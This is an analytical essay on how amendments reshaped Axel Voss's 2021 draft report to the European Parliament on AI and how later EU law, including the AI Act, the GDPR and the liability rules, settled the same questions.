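Voss wanted readers to worry much more about losing the AI race than about the technology itself. In paragraph 8 of the draft, he wrote that AI has no "magical powers" and that Europe did not need to rewrite its laws completely to counter new threats or stop intelligent machines from taking over. The Left changed this into a demand to rewrite some laws for those purposes, so its amendment, as worded, called for legislation against a machine takeover. This was probably an editing accident, because the same members wanted to delete the later paragraph on superintelligence. The negotiators removed the whole sentence and added S&D's point that some uses of AI endanger fundamental rights and need policymakers' attention.

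In paragraph 14, Voss went further and described the vast majority of AI systems in use as "almost or even completely risk-free". He cited no study for this. His examples were automatic translation, gaming machines, factory robots and "Eureka machines", a term he did not explain. He concluded that very few uses were risky and that only those required regulation.

Most of the amendments to this paragraph concerned its claims about quantity. S&D members proposed "majority" instead of "vast majority", the Greens "many" and The Left "some". Voss withdrew the words "or even completely". The Greens also objected to one of his examples, automatic translation, because it can reproduce discrimination. In the adopted report, "the majority" of systems are "low-risk", translation is still an example, and "some" uses require regulation and safeguards. The negotiators removed "only" from both halves of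 Voss's conclusion, which had ruled out new duties for all other uses. This mattered because the AI Act would base its duties on risk.

Voss had concluded from all this that public debate should focus more on AI's enormous potential. The Greens and The Left wanted to delete that paragraph. The negotiators kept the reference to AI's potential but tied the debate to transparency, fairness and accountability. They also included an argument by Bourgeois of the ECR that safeguards would increase people's trust and so help them benefit from AI. Bourgeois still abstained in the final vote.

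### Narrow AI and superintelligence

In paragraph 12, Voss wrote that AI was still limited to tasks in "domain-specific niches", such as playing chess or recognising faces. Experts call this narrow or weak AI. Even a self-driving car, he explained, combines several single-task systems to map its surroundings. General AI could handle many kinds of intellectual task, and superintelligence would surpass people. Voss considered both speculative and thought there were "significant doubts" that they were possible at all.

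In one amendment, S&D members agreed that most existing systems were narrow but added that this was changing. They wrote that leading research institutions were aiming for multi-purpose systems, whose wider range brought new opportunities and risks. They cited Stanford's work on foundation models, which developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to many tasks. In another amendment, the same members did not expect general AI soon, but noted that several experts thought modest improvements to existing systems, with more data and computing power, might be enough to replace human intellectual abilities in a wide range of tasks.

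The negotiators used neither warning. Paragraph 15 of the adopted report still describes AI as limited to "clearly defined tasks in domain-specific niches", but mentions image recognition instead of facial recognition. It still treats superintelligence as hypothetical, but no longer calls the doubts about it "significant". The negotiators added racial and sex discrimination as harms that AI was already causing, which was the Greens' main concern. They left out a sentence that Voss had proposed, despite his doubts, saying it would be prudent to invest in research, monitoring and precautions against more powerful AI. The final text therefore says less about the possible loss of human control than the draft, in which Voss had at least mentioned machines that might "break free".

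The claim about niches was already questionable in 2021. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before, could translate, summarise and write simple programs without separate training for each task. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, less than seven months after the plenary vote. As of late 2026, a single general-purpose model can write complex software and prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. S&D's second warning was close to what happened, although the later models needed new training methods as well as more data and computing power.

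General-purpose models also undermine Voss's way of counting harmless systems. He could call a translation program low-risk because it only translated, but a general-purpose model that translates may also be able to help someone break into a computer network. Its developer cannot know in advance what each customer will do with it. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for such models, and the EU added them before passing the law in 2024. Benifei, who negotiated the Act for Parliament with Tudorache, had signed both of the unused warnings.

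## How the text changed on data protection, regulation and policing

Voss believed that most AI is harmless, so in his roadmap he favoured light duties for developers and more use of AI by the police. He also blamed data protection law for holding European companies back.

### Data protection

Voss treated the GDPR as an obstacle in four paragraphs of the draft. In the study on health, he wrote that the GDPR's limits on time and purpose, and the different ways member states interpret them, had caused legal uncertainty and discouraged cooperation. He added that the requirement for specific consent made medical data hard to reuse, which delayed discoveries.

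In the study on competitiveness, Voss argued that autonomous AI systems conflict with several GDPR principles, including purpose limitation and data minimisation. Purpose limitation bars organisations from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for, and data minimisation lets them collect only what they need. Elsewhere, he suggested that strict rules could make AI more biased by leaving developers with too little data, and that American and Chinese developers did not have this problem.

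Voss's evidence was thin. His paragraph on health research cites only a report on transferring health data to other countries, which is a narrower problem. The GDPR also has exceptions for scientific research, although member states apply them differently. His complaint about national interpretations was therefore stronger than his complaint about the principles.

The official draft contained no request to change the GDPR. That request was in the full version, a European Parliament (2021) document on Voss's website, and he tabled it in December with 11 EPP colleagues. They called for a "limited revision" that would replace or reinterpret purpose limitation, data minimisation, informed consent and the duty to inform people about the use of their data. Minimisation would give way to "data sovereignty", under which users would decide what happened to their data. The change would have been substantial,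 since purpose limitation and minimisation are among the regulation's basic principles. Jörgen Warborn separately proposed that public bodies and their private partners could use personal data for projects of public good unless people opted out.

In the European Parliament's fourth volume of amendments, the Greens copied some of Voss's paragraphs and removed the parts that would have weakened the law. Both wanted national authorities to apply the GDPR uniformly and to have better resources. Voss also wanted the law to state clearly that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against others, such as the freedom to run a business. The Greens left this out, although the GDPR's preamble already says much the same. Both asked for practical guidelines and a checklist on anonymisation, but the Greens added that anyone who re-identifies a person in anonymised data needs a legal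 basis under the GDPR.

Bertuzzi reported that left-to-centre MEPs insisted on removing the calls to reform the GDPR. The adopted report instead calls for the GDPR to be applied more uniformly, with better-equipped authorities and clearer guidance. This is close to the Greens' version. Voss therefore got support for making the GDPR easier to follow but not for relaxing it.

### How much to regulate

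In paragraph 108, Voss repeated that only a minority of high-risk uses needed legal safeguards and concluded that businesses should regulate themselves in other cases. S&D members, the Greens and The Left asked to delete the paragraph. The Left also objected to the risk-based approach because it leaves supposedly low-risk systems without proper oversight. Its members wanted to ban systems that contradict fundamental rights and to require an assessment of the others before sale.

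Benifei and his S&D colleagues accepted different levels of risk but wrote that "low-risk" does not mean "risk-free". Tudorache made only small changes, such as writing that regulation should depend "mostly" instead of "solely" on risk. The adopted report keeps Voss's distinction between high and low risk and asks for strict additional safeguards for high-risk uses. It replaces the draft's language on self-regulation with a statement that many low-risk uses may need transparency rules.

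He also wanted to exempt AI that one business sells to another, arguing that companies can settle liability and other problems by contract and that new legal duties are hardest on small firms. Liesje Schreinemacher and three Renew colleagues supported the exemption but added that small firms often have a weak bargaining position against large ones. The Greens saw this imbalance as a reason not to leave everything to contracts, and wrote that legislation might be necessary to protect small businesses from dominant suppliers. The negotiators adopted most of the Greens' version and dropped the exemption.

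Paragraph 117 concerned who should check an AI system before it goes on sale. Voss thought it was enough for developers to assess the risks themselves, with authorities monitoring the market and enforcing the rules afterwards. He warned that heavier procedures could make some businesses unviable. But he and 14 EPP colleagues then proposed an amendment that added an independent assessment for high-risk systems. The Left wanted an independent authority to carry out this stricter assessment. The adopted report combines self-assessment with independent checks and market surveillance, and omits the warning about unviable businesses.

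Voss's draft called for high-risk systems to keep logs of their activity and to have "kill switches" that would let a person stop them at any moment. S&D members and the Greens also asked to delete this paragraph, although it would have placed duties on developers. They probably preferred to settle such details in the AI Act, since the same S&D members also tried to delete the paragraphs on classifying high-risk AI and on ethical guidelines. Eva Kaili and four S&D colleagues instead wanted to add a "black box" that would record the logic behind each decision. The adopted report keeps the logs and renames the switches "stop buttons".

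Voss had more success with his doubts about technical requirements. He called efforts to remove all bias from algorithms "frequently misguided" because no data set is free of bias, and he wanted to revisit the requirement that training data be "complete and free of errors". Benifei signed one amendment to delete the draft's paragraph on this and another that kept the claim about bias but said the requirement had to be "balanced". The Greens also kept the claim. The adopted report accepts that developers cannot always remove all bias, but also calls for more transparent data sets and for lawmakers to consider mandatory human rights checks.

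Voss argued that developers cannot always explain how a system reached its result and that companies need to protect their trade secrets. The Left wanted to promote explainability without these reservations. The adopted report says meaningful transparency is helpful in many cases but not always possible, and it calls for trade secrets to be protected against industrial espionage.

### Liability

Voss had been Parliament's rapporteur for its 2020 resolution on liability for AI, and the draft follows the same approach. He saw no need to rewrite liability law completely. Under fault-based liability, a victim must normally prove that someone acted carelessly, which can be difficult when nobody outside the company knows how its system works. For high-risk AI, Voss proposed compulsory insurance and strict liability, meaning that the operator pays for harm even if it was not careless. For other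 AI, the operator would be presumed at fault unless it proved otherwise.

Benifei and his colleagues wanted a special liability regime for AI but asked to delete Voss's proposal and wait for the Commission's. The Greens also sought to remove strict liability and insurance. On the right, Geert Bourgeois feared abuse by claimants and wanted a careful assessment before any shift in the burden of proof. The Left cited Voss's 2020 resolution in several amendments and even wanted strict liability to cover unclassified systems that had repeatedly caused serious harm.

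The negotiators kept strict liability and insurance for high-risk AI, as well as the presumption of fault for other systems. On these points, Voss asked for more protection than the critics who wanted to delete them, at least until the Commission made its proposal.

### A board or an agency?

Paragraph 104 called for a well-funded mechanism to supervise AI law across the EU. Voss preferred a European AI Board to "a costly new EU Agency for AI". The Commission's proposed AI Act included a board made up mainly of national supervisory authorities. Voss wanted to add a wide range of EU bodies, including the Fundamental Rights Agency, the cybersecurity agency and standards organisations. MEPs tabled 11 amendments on the question.

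| Amendment | Tabled by | Preferred supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 826 | Ibán García Del Blanco and four others, S&D | A new agency |
| 827 | Greens/EFA | No preference |
| 828 | Ernő Schaller-Baross and Edina Tóth, NI | A board |
| 829 | Voss and 16 others, EPP | A board that includes business, research and civil society groups without votes |
| 830 | Ansip and five others, Renew | A board that includes private-sector representatives |
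| 831 | Tudorache, Ansip and Stéphane Séjourné, Renew | The proposed board, without criticism of an agency |
| 832 | Benifei and seven others, S&D | An unspecified "body" |
| 833 | Kaili and four others, S&D | A board |
| 834 | The Left | A board, as in the draft, but without the expert group on AI |
| 835 | The same five as 833, S&D | Consider a regulatory agency |
| 836 | García Del Blanco and five others, S&D | A new agency |

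García Del Blanco called an agency the most cost-effective solution, contradicting Voss. It would guide national authorities, review incident reports each year and help small firms comply. Kaili proposed a much more powerful agency that could investigate complaints and evidence from whistle-blowers, and approve or reject sensitive uses of algorithms. Her amendment refers to a procedure that "we proposed for the public sector", but contains no such procedure. She probably copied the passage from a study or position paper without removing the reference.

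Three S&D members, Kumpula-Natri, Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques and Sven Mikser, signed all five of the group's amendments to the paragraph, some of which conflicted. Not all five contradict each other, because a board and an agency could exist together. Ansip and Séjourné of Renew also signed conflicting amendments, one that "strongly" preferred a board to a costly agency and another that removed the preference. The Left, normally Voss's strongest opponent, kept his criticism of an agency and removed only the expert group from his list.

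The choice between a board and an agency affects enforcement as well as cost. A board of national authorities can coordinate their work, but it depends on their staff and their willingness to enforce the law. An agency can build its own expertise and, if lawmakers give it the power, investigate companies itself. Voss complained that national authorities interpreted the GDPR differently, which could have supported either choice. In amendment 837, he and 14 colleagues drew another lesson from the GDPR, arguing that courts and regulators act too slowly after the fact and that the EU also needs standards, certification and regulatory sandboxes.

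The adopted report calls only for consistent coordination, implementation and enforcement across the EU. The wording is mostly Ansip's, but the negotiators left out his preference for a board and did not choose an agency either.

### Regulatory sandboxes

The groups were closer on sandboxes, though they disagreed about how much freedom companies should have in them. Voss and the Greens both described testing "outside the strict application of regulatory rules" but under official supervision. In the last volume of amendments, Ansip and seven Renew colleagues wanted companies to experiment in an unregulated area. Evžen Tošenovský of the ECR wanted small firms to test products directly on the market. The Left feared that companies would escape some data protection duties when testing systems on personal data.

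The adopted report includes the sandboxes Voss wanted. It supports testing under real-world conditions, but in a controlled environment and before a product goes on the market. It omits the phrase about testing outside the rules, and the new wording partly addressed The Left's objection.

### Facial recognition

In paragraph 151, Voss wanted the police to use "real-time facial recognition in select locations" to prevent and investigate serious crimes. This technology compares people's faces with a database as they pass a camera. He did not say who would choose the locations or whether the police would need a judge's permission. He also thought carefully developed algorithms might be more efficient and neutral than human officers. Earlier in the draft, however, he had written that algorithms learn to discriminate from the society they observe and that none is completely impartial.

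Voss feared that bans adopted without an assessment of proportionality could hamper European companies and even make people less safe, but he supplied no such assessment for his own proposal. His examples of useful biometric technology included identifying victims of human trafficking and penalising illegal parking. Identifying trafficking victims is a good argument against a complete ban, but few people would accept constant identification in the street to catch badly parked cars.

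Parliament had taken almost the opposite position four weeks before the date of his draft. On 6 October 2021, MEPs adopted a resolution on AI in policing by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. According to *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021), the resolution called for a ban on facial recognition by police and judicial authorities, at least as mass surveillance in public spaces. Computer Weekly reported that MEPs also rejected amendments that critics thought would enable such surveillance. If Parliament had adopted paragraph 151, it would have taken conflicting positions within a few months.

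The negotiators kept real-time facial recognition, the police use of AI that Voss had singled out for support, out of the adopted report. Ansip had asked in February to leave policing to Parliament's separate work, but the negotiators kept some general passages on policing. In these, Parliament supports using AI to help identify and counter crime, warns of automated discrimination, and asks for human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions.

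### The suspicion about the AI Act

The draft gives some support for the charge, reported by Bertuzzi, that Voss was trying to link AIDA's report to the AI Act. The requirement that data be "complete and free of errors", which Voss wanted to revisit, comes from the Commission's proposal for the Act. His paragraphs on the board, the checks before sale and the definition of AI also concern questions that the Act's negotiators had to settle. But a report on AI policy in 2021 could hardly leave out the main law then under negotiation. The parliamentary officials who played down the connection also had a good argument, because the Act's negotiators did not have to follow AIDA.

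Voss got the risk-based approach, regulatory sandboxes and some police uses of AI into the adopted report. The first two were already in the Commission's proposal, so their appearance in the final AI Act is not evidence that he influenced it.

### What later EU law decided

The AI Act became law in 2024. It leaves most low-risk AI to voluntary codes but requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. It has no general exemption for sales between businesses. Most developers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act may assess those systems themselves, but many products that already needed an independent check, such as some medical devices, still need one. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow a person to stop them. Their data must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", which is softer than the requirement Voss had criticised.

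The Act created a board of member states' representatives and an AI Office within the Commission, but no independent agency. Voss had wanted the Fundamental Rights Agency, the cybersecurity agency and the three standards organisations on the board, but they have permanent seats in an advisory forum instead. The Act also requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes.

Facial recognition remained the hardest dispute. According to *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022), by the digital rights network EDRi, the Commission's proposal banned live identification in public spaces but not identification from recordings, which is far more common. The EPP tried to restore the proposal's exceptions for emergencies such as the search for a missing person. Agence Europe reported that Geoffroy Didier, who had signed many of Voss's AIDA amendments, accused the political groups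 that refused these exceptions of putting ideology before safety. Parliament nevertheless supported a ban on live identification in public spaces in June 2023 (Pingen, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*).

The final Act allows the police to use real-time biometric identification in public spaces to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority beforehand. Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate Party MEP, objected that European arrest warrants for the listed crimes cover more than 6,000 people, which could justify permanent surveillance. The approval requirement limits this risk, but how much depends on how strictly judges and authorities apply it.

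In 2022 the Commission proposed a liability directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case, but it dropped the proposal in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. It does not include the strict liability for operators or the compulsory insurance that Voss had wanted.

The EU has since begun to loosen some of these rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act and the GDPR. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

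That agreement did not cover the GDPR, which the Commission had dealt with in a separate proposal. The GDPR proposal would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without consent and for researchers to reuse data collected for another purpose. Both changes address complaints Voss made in 2021, but the proposal keeps data minimisation, the principle he had wanted to replace.
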